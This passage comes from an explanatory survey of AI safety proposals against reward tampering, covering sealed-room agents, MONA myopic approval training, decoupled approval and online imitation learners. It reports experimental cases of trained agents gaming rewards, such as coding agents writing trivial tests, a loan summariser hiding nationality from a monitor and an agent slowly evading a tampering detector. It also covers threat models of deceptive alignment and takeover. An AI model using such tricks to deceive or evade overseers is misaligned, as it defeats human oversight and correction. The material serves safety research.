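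Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as a more serious concern than deception. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and because it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

The room also limits which questions an operator can usefully ask. In Wei Dai's example, somebody asks whether their symptoms need emergency treatment, and the true answer is yes. If the agent said so, the operator would leave and the agent would lose its remaining reward, so it says no. Giving a single reward at the end of the episode, whenever that comes, would partly fix this, and Cohen agreed that designers could do so. But he also accepted that an operator must be able to judge the work without leaving.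 A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside and come back better informed, but the agent's reward would depend on how promising the proposal looked in the room.

Cohen and colleagues respond to this in the journal version with two variants. In one, two agents share the room and argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The operator decides who won, but both agents lose if the door opens early. This variant adapts AI safety via debate, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that relies on an opponent to expose misleading arguments.

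The other variant has no reward. At the end of an episode the operator reads a description of some event and types in c, the probability they now give it. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of log c if the event will happen and log(1 − c) if it will not, so it does best by teaching the operator things that improve their predictions. It predicts the outcome from a record of earlier events and does not model its actions as changing that record, so it has no incentive to cause the event, like the counterfactual agents in the previous section. This variant still depends on the operator's ability to state an honest probability, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that it reduces the chance of deception.

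### Why the room and the short horizon need each other

Without a sealed room, a short horizon does not remove the incentive to intervene if the agent can interfere quickly, as the break-even table in the first section showed. An agent in ordinary debate cares only about winning the current argument, but Cohen argued on the forum that either side would still have an incentive to get the operator to build another AI system that takes over the world, replaces the operator and settles the debate in that side's favor.

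Boxing an agent only delays interference with its reward if the agent also values reward from later episodes. The agent cannot interfere while the room is closed, but it can use one episode to persuade the operator to rig the equipment for all the later ones. Suppose there are 100 episodes of ten steps, with a maximum reward of 1 per step, and honest work earns 700 in total. Giving up the reward from one episode for a 0.9 chance of full reward in the other 99 earns an expected 891.

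| Design | Interfering outside during the episode | Interfering outside for the sake of later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no room | Pays if the agent is quick enough | Has no value |
| Room, long horizon | Impossible while the door is shut | Pays, by way of an operator who leaves |
| Both | Impossible while the door is shut | Has no value |

One commenter doubted that the room matters. He argued that an agent that does not want to get out does not need to be locked in, and that wireheading works as a safety valve, because an agent that can get full reward by manipulating the operator will not try anything harder. On this view, training operators to resist manipulation makes the design more dangerous, because some other way out may then be easier. Cohen disagreed, holding that the agent lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the room is secure, and that if the commenter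 was right about the room, the design was not safe.

Cohen's position implies that designers should make the operator as hard to manipulate as possible. The commenter's position implies the opposite, because each such improvement would put more pressure on the room's security, and that pressure would grow with the agent's ability. Cohen's position follows from the causal diagram, in which a secure room leaves no path to the outside, however capable the agent is. But it gives no protection if the designers have overlooked a way for information to leave, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one.

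## Short-sighted agents trained on human approval

An agent that answers email or runs a warehouse cannot work in a sealed room like BoMAI's. Its designers can still give it a short horizon, but then it will never do anything whose benefit comes later, such as spending a day on repairs. An overseer, usually a person, can get round this by judging how useful each action will be in the long run and adding that judgement to the action's reward. The agent can then choose actions with later benefits while looking only one step ahead.

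Researchers call this kind of feedback approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) credits Paul Christiano with proposing approval-directed agents in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA, a recent version of the idea.

### The two objectives

At step i, an ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest expected value of

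r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + … , up to the last step,

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA keeps the first term and replaces all the others with a single number:

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or any response from its environment that it could act on. Changing the training takes little work. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and let the usual algorithm treat every step as a complete episode.

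In ordinary training, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier actions that led to it, whether or not anyone understands why they led to it. Under MONA, an early action is rewarded only according to how useful the overseer expects it to be. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. MONA is therefore a defence against what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward.

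They also prove two results about performance, assuming perfect training. If the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, the MONA agent is optimal too. If it equals the future reward that some expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy exploits the flaw, and an overseer who based approval on that policy's future reward would teach the agent to do the same. So the approval has to reflect what people want as well as predict future reward accurately.

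### The camera problem with a horizon of one day

Suppose each step lasts a day and the agent counts only that day's reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0.7, and a day spent preparing to interfere with the camera earns nothing, so the agent never starts a plan that needs a full day or more of preparation.

A one-day horizon can fail to prevent interference when preparation takes only part of the day. If preparation takes a fraction s of the day and succeeds with probability p, interference is worth p(1 − s), which is more than 0.7 when s is below 1 − 0.7/p. For interference to be worthwhile, the agent must therefore finish preparing within about 5.3 hours if p = 0.9, or within 7.2 hours if success is certain. Holding up a sheet of paper takes seconds, so s is close to 0 and interference is worthwhile if p is above 0.7, just as it would be with no horizon limit.

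With approval, the score again includes the rest of the year, as the overseer expects it to go. An overseer who expects 0.7 a day for the remaining 364 days adds 254.8 to the score of an honest day, for a total of 255.5. The scores of the other plans depend on what the overseer understands.

| Today's action | Reward today | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 254.8 | 255.5 |
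| First of ten days' preparation, purpose not understood | 0 | at most 254.8 | at most 254.8 |
| Cover the camera within minutes, overseer notices | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| Cover the camera within minutes, overseer does not notice | about 1 | 254.8 | about 255.8 |
| Repairs that raise later work to 0.9 a day | 0 | 327.6 | 327.6 |

The agent now does the repairs, which a short-sighted agent without approval would refuse. It also declines the ten-day plan, however likely the plan is to succeed, even though the overseer doesn't know the plan is harmful. But if the agent can cover the camera in one step, preventing this depends on the overseer noticing it. A more capable agent can do more in each step, so the designers would have to keep making the steps smaller. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely smaller than anything the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. They concede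 that this may be a severe constraint for a strongly superhuman system, and that its size is unknown.

### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two language-model tasks and one small grid environment. Each language task had two steps, and the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Both methods received the same feedback in these tasks, so they differed only in whether later rewards could strengthen earlier actions.

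The first was the programming task described in the section on causal diagrams, in which the model writes ten tests and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Since the model could already solve such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list, although both agents had tried the trick during training, because only ordinary training reinforced it.

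In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct answer always matched nationality (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The model gained 1 for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

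The ordinary learner scored above that limit and still avoided the monitor's penalties almost entirely. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Switching the nationality labels greatly reduced the ordinary learner's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged at about 0.4, the most an honest agent could reach. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentions of nationality were rewarded, but the ordinary learner still hid it. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training.

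The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is similar to the camera problem. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera looks along the bottom row, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. By pushing one box in front of the camera first, it can get both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the loss from 100 moves, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera always increases the total reward if the agent can get both boxes in before the episode ends.

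For this grid, the researchers calculated the overseer's approval by finding the best policy under a corrected reward, which gave +1 for the first box and −1 for the second, and using that policy's expected future reward. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box, as intended, and it became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. When the approval contained random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance and no tampering. The agent also needed a longer horizon when it received no approval, though it tampered less than with very inaccurate approval.

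In another version, the agent needed up to three translucent boxes to block the camera, and the longest safe horizon increased with the number of boxes needed. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest route to tampering takes. The results also held for a small neural network. When the researchers began with a network that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

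The loan and programming results are better evidence than the grid results, because the overseer's feedback in those tasks ignored the flaw that the agent exploited, whereas the approval on the grid already contained the right answer. But the loan and programming tasks had only two steps, the minimum for a multi-step hack, and the models were weak. A fourth environment, a series of auctions between two agents, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling through the size of their bids, but settled on ordinary bidding under both training methods.

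### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could judge an action more accurately by seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A copy of the model, kept frozen during training, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and its decisions depended on nationality again.

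They conclude that approval must depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer, not on what actually happens. They rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. This is restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't carry out. They prefer that the overseer estimate how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. A prediction market or a research team could make better estimates, but traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and predict a high reward without saying why. In the least safe, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

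Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* examines how the way approval is constructed affects the method. It reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to learned approval. In another proposed extension, a strong model advises a weaker, trusted model and is rewarded only for whether the weaker model approves of the advice. If the strong model were instead rewarded for how well the weaker model then does, the frozen-model failure could return.

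### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Under MONA, the agent still gets a score for the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the score can earn a high one. Uesato and colleagues remove this connection by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, called the query. Training then adjusts the probability of the query according to the approval it receives. They compare this to an agent that describes each action to a person and gets a score before acting, which would be safe but slow. Drawing the two actions separately has a similar effect and lets the overseer answer later.

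In the camera problem, suppose the overseer scores honest work 0.7 and covering the camera 0, but covering the camera adds 1 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes receives 0.7 for working and 1 for covering, so it learns to cover. Suppose instead that the agent draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, and that it covers the camera 10% of the time. The extra 1 then arrives in 10% of cases, whichever action it asks about. Working averages 0.8 and covering averages 0.1, so the gap is still 0.7, as in the overseer's own scores, and training favours work.

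The proof relies on the fact that training a policy in this way depends only on differences between the scores of actions. If the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query, and the query is independent of the action that caused the corruption, the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback. A similar proof covers Q-learning, with a correction for actions that the agent asks about more often.

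A sheet of paper with a 1 on it breaks their assumption because it replaces the score instead of adding to it. In the example, working would then average 0.73 and covering the camera 0.1. The gap shrinks, but it disappears only if the agent covers the camera all the time, and then the agent learns nothing. Corruption that favours particular queries is more dangerous. If covering the camera raised only the score for covering it, that action would average 0.1 when the agent did it 10% of the time, and would score higher than working once the agent did it more than 70% of the time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method still works if actions that corrupt the score are rare enough at each step.

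The test environment was a simulated 3D building where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback score, so the agent could change the score by pushing or throwing the blocks. An earlier agent, trained on the true rewards, supplied the approval without accounting for tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
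| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on true rewards it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement came from the short horizon. The short-sighted agents that got feedback on their own actions tampered only when their route to the apples took them past the blocks. Uesato and colleagues warn against relying on the short horizon, because a single action could be enough to tamper if it is an instruction that sets off a long series of movements. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent trained without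 it, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

### Whether the overseer can do the agent's planning

The main objection to approval is that it asks too much of the overseer, who has to judge an action before seeing its results. In ordinary training, a person who doesn't know whether an email was a good idea can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

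The MONA paper accepts the loss of performance and advises against using the method on current systems, for which it recommends more monitoring. Its concern is with training against a monitor. Suppose an agent that is supposed to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the code. An ordinary learner might discover that compressing the code gets it past the scanner. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressed code does not look more useful to the overseer. The paper compares weak monitors to weak antibiotics, which leave behind the resistant bacteria. MONA helps most when nobody can see the problem, but developers will be reluctant to give up performance to fix a problem they can't see.

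A more theoretical objection is that there is nothing special about a short horizon. Take any rule M(s, a) that gives approval to action a in state s. Ordinary training with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest M available in the next state s′)

has the same best policy. If the approval encourages harmful long-term plans, so will the equivalent reward, and if it does not, neither will the reward. On this view, safety depends entirely on how the overseer arrives at the numbers.

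Defenders of approval can accept the mathematics and reply that people make different mistakes when specifying a reward than when approving actions. A small error in a reward may give an extreme plan the highest score, as when the boat circled for items instead of finishing the race. An overseer judging each turn would have stopped approving after the first lap. A dangerous plan can succeed under approval only if each step looks good to the overseer on its own.

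Critics answer that a competent overseer will approve steps because of where they lead. If gaining control of more equipment helps the task, the overseer will approve of that too, and an overseer who would object could have penalised it through a reward instead. The disagreement is about whether people can judge a step other than by predicting its results. The disagreement seems less serious if the overseer is more capable than the agent, for example because copies of the agent help judge.

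### Misleading the overseer within one step

Under the theorem described in the section on causal diagrams, a MONA agent keeps an incentive to control its own approval. For example, it can flatter a user, or write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not address this. In the camera problem, an agent that persuades the overseer that its preparations are repairs would earn the 327.6 for a repair day and could then carry out the ten-day plan. Letting the agent explain its actions can help the overseer judge them, but it also makes this kind of deception easier. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a trick completed in one step is usually easier to detect than one spread over many, provided designers choose steps small enough to evaluate.

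Decoupling does not fully solve the problem either. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that an overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and anything a person learns changes their state of mind. In an example adapted from Richard Ngo, an agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded, but one who does not read it cannot predict the novel's effects. If the overseer rejects whatever they haven't seen, the agent can only do things with obvious and immediate benefits.

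### Short-sighted agents that cooperate across time

An agent that counts only its present reward might still act as if it had a long horizon. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But if the agent reasons that its predecessor thinks the same way, it may conclude that pressing means its predecessor pressed too. Pressing would then leave it with −9, and refusing would leave it with 0. In the camera problem, an agent might prepare today because that suggests earlier versions of itself have also been preparing. The theorem about MONA does not cover this, since it concerns only what an action causes.

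An agent that doesn't know which step it is in can reach a similar result. Suppose pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step does better by not pressing. One commenter on the post expects current training methods to discourage an agent from cooperating with other versions of itself, because these methods adjust each action according to that action's reward. The commenter thinks selecting among whole policies might encourage such cooperation, and is still concerned about agents that are unsure of their situation, because training seems to put little or no pressure on them to ignore that uncertainty. Short-horizon training could also produce a system with long-run aims of its own, which only tests of the trained system can reveal.

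### Goals about the world and goals about the output

A short horizon limits how far ahead an agent looks, but not what it cares about. An agent that wants the overseer's approval within the next second still wants something to happen in the world. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that such an agent has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry if it can. It could equally adopt the proximal model, in which approval is the number the cable carries, and interfere with the cable.

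Some researchers therefore want a stricter kind of myopia, in which the agent's goal concerns only its own output. For example, the agent might try to produce the text that best fits some standard, without considering what happens after someone reads it. "Output" here has to mean the program's mathematically defined result. If it meant the contents of a memory cell, the goal would be about the world again, and the agent could gain by changing the cell.

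This distinction is hard to make precise, because any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected consequences. Supporters reply that the score must not be calculated from the consequences, which rules out approval based on predicted results. Comparing the output with what a trusted person would have produced meets that condition, at least for the consequences of the agent's own output.

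## Imitation learners

An imitation learner has no reward to secure. It learns from a record of what a person did in many situations, predicts what that person would do in the current one, and takes that action. Training adjusts each prediction to match a choice the person has already made, so the learner cannot gain by influencing the choice.

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation learners are safe because no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An imitator that took over the world and let everyone die would be a very poor imitator on both counts. A better learner should imitate people more accurately, so this protection should grow with ability.

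Suppose an imitator copies a worker who keeps the box in the camera problem at 0.7. It covers the camera only if it predicts that the worker would. It never compares the value of honest work with the value of covering the camera, so the chance of success p and the preparation time s do not affect its choice. However, its predictions can be wrong, and the errors can compound, because one odd action can lead to a situation that the record does not cover, where the next prediction is worse.

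### Acting only where the models agree

Earlier theorems about imitation avoid this problem by assuming that the world restarts. For example, a driving program that gets a new car after every crash can keep learning after it crashes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email, since nobody can restart a relationship with a client. The imitator keeps learning for as long as it runs, and when it is unsure, it asks for help from the person it copies, called the demonstrator.

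The imitator starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The designers set α, a small number.
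3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose α is 0.15 and three policies remain on the list.

| Policy | Weight | Honest work | Repairs | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
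| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitator drops C, because 0.1 is less than 0.15 × 1. It then works honestly with probability 0.7, does repairs with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. It never covers the camera on its own, because policy A gives that action zero probability. If α were small enough to keep C, the imitator would ask every time, because A and C have no action in common.

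If the demonstrator's true policy is among those the imitator keeps as candidates, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to choose it. Cohen and colleagues adapted this caution from the pessimistic agent, which values each plan by its worst plausible outcome.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated travel agency, where a demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, and randomizes her choices with fixed probabilities that suit the client. A client leaves when the recommendations clearly stop matching those probabilities. The imitator began with about half a million possible policies and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left.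 Clients make requests on only three of every eight steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of the recommendations.

### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among those the imitator considers. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

Let w be the prior weight of the true policy, A the number of possible actions, and θ the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that

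E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, summed over all steps, where s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The imitator may keep asking forever, but it has to ask less and less often. The true policy provably stays among the kept policies at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, so designers should set α well below w.

The safety result limits how much more likely the imitator can make events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator chose every action. While the imitator keeps the true policy among its candidates, the probability that it chooses an action on its own is at most the probability that the demonstrator would choose it. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. Each step therefore multiplies the probability of any course of events by at most 1 + θ, compared with the demonstrator acting alone. If θ is 0.1 for ten steps, an event becomes at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times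 as likely.

The imitator might ask unusually often on the very course of events that leads to a disaster, and the proof has to allow for that. Let P_d be the probability that the disaster happens within t steps if the demonstrator always acts, and P_i the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy is still among those kept. Then

P_i ≤ P_d × exp((t² s / P_i)^(1/3)).

The published theorem solves this for P_i by showing that P_i goes to 0 as P_d does. The proof doesn't require a limit on how bad the disaster could be, but it does require the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the machine chose it. Clients who write differently to a machine would break this condition.

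The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. With a year of daily choices between two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true policy, and an α of 0.001, the imitator keeps the true policy with probability at least 99%, and s is about 5 × 10^11. The bound then holds P_i below 1% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the disaster is below about 10^−819,000, which nobody could establish about a person.

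Most of this looseness comes from the worst-case bound on asking. If the imitator's probabilities of asking add up to at most ten during the year, the disaster becomes at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, so the probability of a one-in-a-billion event stays below one in 45,000. Operators can monitor this total because the imitator calculates each probability itself.

The constant s also grows quickly as w shrinks. If w is ten times smaller and the designers reduce α to match, s is about 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and suggest that the demonstrator act alone at first. If each early action ruled out half of the remaining weight, nineteen actions would raise the true policy's weight from one in a million to about a half.

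*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that introduced the paper, presents the theorem as a limit on what a mesa-optimiser could achieve. A mesa-optimiser is a program with its own goals that arises inside a trained system. One commenter described a bad case with N decisions and N policies on the list, all but one of them treacherous. At one decision, not known in advance, all the treacherous policies predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single treacherous policy disagrees while the rest predict correctly. Every decision therefore sets one policy against all the others, and the imitator cannot tell which side is right. It has to ask N times, which would mean a million times for a million policies of equal weight.

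Cohen's side replied that the case is far-fetched, because most wrong policies make mistakes early and lose their weight within a few observations. They argued that this leaves only policies that could predict perfectly and err at one chosen moment, and that the number of questions then depends on how much weight those policies have compared with the true policy. Another commenter sketched an algorithm for demonstrators who never act at random. If treacherous policies have a combined weight of at most ε and the true policy a weight of at least δ, the algorithm asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or around 17 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. A participant who accepted the calculation still thought that ε/δ might be hopelessly large in practice. The same participant pointed out that running many models side by side, where an efficient system would run one, could multiply the computation needed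 for every action by a similar factor.

### A planner inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. The arguments come mostly from blog posts, and Cohen and Hutter rewrote all of them to fill gaps. According to three of them, good prediction requires a planner inside the predictor, and this planner would pursue its own goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward the *attention director* argument in 2008. To predict a person well, a system may have to decide which thoughts are worth thinking. The part that decides, the director, aims at accurate prediction, and a planner can pursue most goals better after seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter first note that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. They mainly reply that the director has only ever seen its choices affect the calculation it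 belongs to. The simplest model that fits its experience ends when the calculation does. A model in which its choices also change things on Earth must include a connection that the director has never observed. Knowing a lot about Earth does not supply this connection, because a planner needs to know what would follow from choices it does not make.

This puts the director in the position of the chess program in the first section, which gives no weight to the possibility of seizing the computer. The reply is convincing when each prediction is made in isolation. But Cohen's argument against reinforcement learners is that the extra complexity nearly vanishes once an agent's work requires it to understand cameras and computers, and an imitator of people needs that understanding too. The difference is that a reinforcement learner sees its actions change the world. That difference shrinks if an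 imitator's outputs affect what it reads next and the same director works across many predictions.

Yudkowsky's *rational subroutine* argument (2023) is that people reason from goals to means, so a system that can simulate them must contain a routine that does the same, and that routine might find that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine has to be given a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. It returns a plan, which somebody or something still has to carry out. For example, a routine could work out which emails would get computers manufactured without sending them. Cohen and Hutter argue that the routine would be dangerous only if it planned over the memory cells of the machine it runs on, which imitating a person never requires.

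This answers the argument as stated. An imitator connected to an email account sends the emails it predicts the person would have sent. Its planning ability could still become dangerous if later training directed it at another goal.

The *deceptive alignment* argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A neural network learns through small changes to its parameters after each example. Suppose that a planner with some unrelated goal arises in the network, and that it knows it is in training. It could imitate people well for now so that training leaves it alone, and pursue its goal after its release. Cohen and Hutter make three points in reply:

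- The paper's examples concern reinforcement learners, so they are not evidence about imitators.
- The planner would need beliefs that training gives it no reason to form. It has no use for the idea that its world continues after the next change to the parameters, or for a view about which part of the world it is.
- The planner could not protect itself. The network must contain a part that computes what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time. "A rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the planner with a constant, or reuse its parameters for something helpful.

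The last point is the most original and the least secure. Cohen and Hutter say that it is not a knockdown argument, because it depends on the network's architecture, and that it gets more complicated when the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates. The argument also depends on training having a use for the planner's parameters, since a very large network with spare capacity might keep a useless planner for a long time.

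### A wrong explanation of the record

The other three arguments suppose that the imitator settles on a false explanation of where the human actions came from, one that fits the data until an important moment. Paul Christiano's *Cartesian demon* argument (2016) resembles Wei Dai's worry about BoMAI. In it, intelligent beings inside one of the predictor's models broadcast correct data until such a moment, then insert a mistake that serves their interests. Christiano claims only that this could happen in the systems people will build.

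Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to choose which data to broadcast. If they sample from worlds that are important and easy to exploit, and happen to pick human behaviour on Earth, then a model that samples from the same set of worlds directly, without any beings, should be simpler. If it were not, people ought to believe the same story about their own lives. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* also disputes that optimal prediction implies danger.

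The reply does not settle the matter, because describing the important worlds directly might take longer than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work out which worlds matter. Wei Dai made a similar argument about good predictors. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant also rejected the comparison with people's own lives. He argued that the simplest program that predicts well on a particular computer may have to reason about which parts of reality are important, but this does not mean that reality works that way. The online imitator partly avoids the dispute. As long as it keeps the true policy, it gives probability 0 to a broadcast mistake that the person would never have made, however much weight the false model has. The dispute then affects how often the imitator asks for help.

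In 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger made the *simplicity of optimality* argument, which holds that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might explain some human actions by the simpler description and then pursue X without human limits. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain the whole record of human actions. A model in which people act like perfect planners in a few contexts and like people in all others is more complex than one without exceptions. And no person has planned perfectly in the relevant sense, since nobody has taken over the world to make sure that a task got done.

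The claim that imitation removes the incentive to intervene in reward provision seems right for a learner that has finished training on plenty of data, but less certain for one partway through training. A network might learn general planning first and only later learn how lazy and limited human planning is, so for a while it would plan better than the humans it imitates. Designers could reduce that risk by giving the network no way to act until training ends.

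The *character destiny* argument comes from a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen. An imitator of human text comes to believe that its own recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligent AI. It predicts how such a story continues, and so takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator should prefer the true explanation, that people on Earth wrote the text, unless someone deliberately sets up the story. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can write that a character took over the world but doesn't know how to do it.

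The rebuttal holds for extinction but not for smaller harms. A writer could easily describe a machine that holds a sheet of paper in front of a camera. An imitator that plays that character while controlling a robot arm needs only human skill to cover the lens.

### What people would do with more power

When the paper by Cohen and Hutter appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader also criticized the simple argument itself, accepting its conclusion but calling its reasoning weak. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so this history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. There are no data on how a person behaves after suddenly gaining such power, so a perfect imitation of a person in that position might well use it.

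A defender answered that people usually gain power slowly and care less about each further gain. Somebody who receives ten million dollars seldom takes wild risks to reach ten trillion, they said, and a good imitator would be equally content. The critic doubted this. He expected at least one person in ten to want ten trillion dollars without other people's broad consent, if they could keep and spend it. He thought imitators would be safe because they would not have godlike abilities, and that their human motives would add much less protection.

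Cohen and Hutter observe that almost nobody wants humanity, including themselves and their families, to die out, and this would probably still be true of people with enormous power. Their evidence that an imitator would not seize control is weaker, because it comes from people who never had the chance. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances and that their imitations would be too. The online imitator's models should disagree in those circumstances, prompting it to ask the demonstrator, but the demonstrator will not have faced the situation either.

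### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

If the worker keeps the box at 0.7, an accurate imitator also keeps it at 0.7, even if a better method would bring it to 0.9. The imitator can outdo the worker only by doing more work. A computer might run it faster than human speed, and the operators can run many copies at once. A hundred copies at ten times human speed would do a thousand days of work every day, which could be valuable for research. It is uncertain how much this extra work would achieve, because some problems may need an idea that the worker would never have. It is also unclear what an accurate imitation of a person working on one problem for a thousand years would look like, since no record of that exists.

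Even a faithful imitator may also be unsafe when run faster or in many copies, because rare failures then happen more often. Suppose the worker would cover the camera on one day in 100,000. One imitator working at human speed would do it about once in 274 years, but a thousand copies would do it about once every hundred days. If the copies also worked ten times as fast, it would happen about every ten days.

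A bigger limitation is that people learn on the job, which an imitator may be unable to do. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued in *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* that imitation cannot reproduce open-ended learning. He thinks the process by which a person comes to understand a new field is far beyond what a predictor can represent, however much text it can consider at once. If a system did keep learning, it would be because surrounding code gathered data and retrained the model.

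Chess illustrates the disagreement. AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. Suppose a predictor were trained on its games at every stage up to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level. The predictor could presumably learn to play like the best version it saw. Sceptics doubt that it could then continue the trend to 3500, far beyond any human player, without further training. Their opponents reply that a language model can write out a search over possible moves as text, evaluate the positions and use the results, much as AlphaZero does. They also think better imitation methods could copy human learning itself over longer periods. No experiment in this exchange tested either claim.

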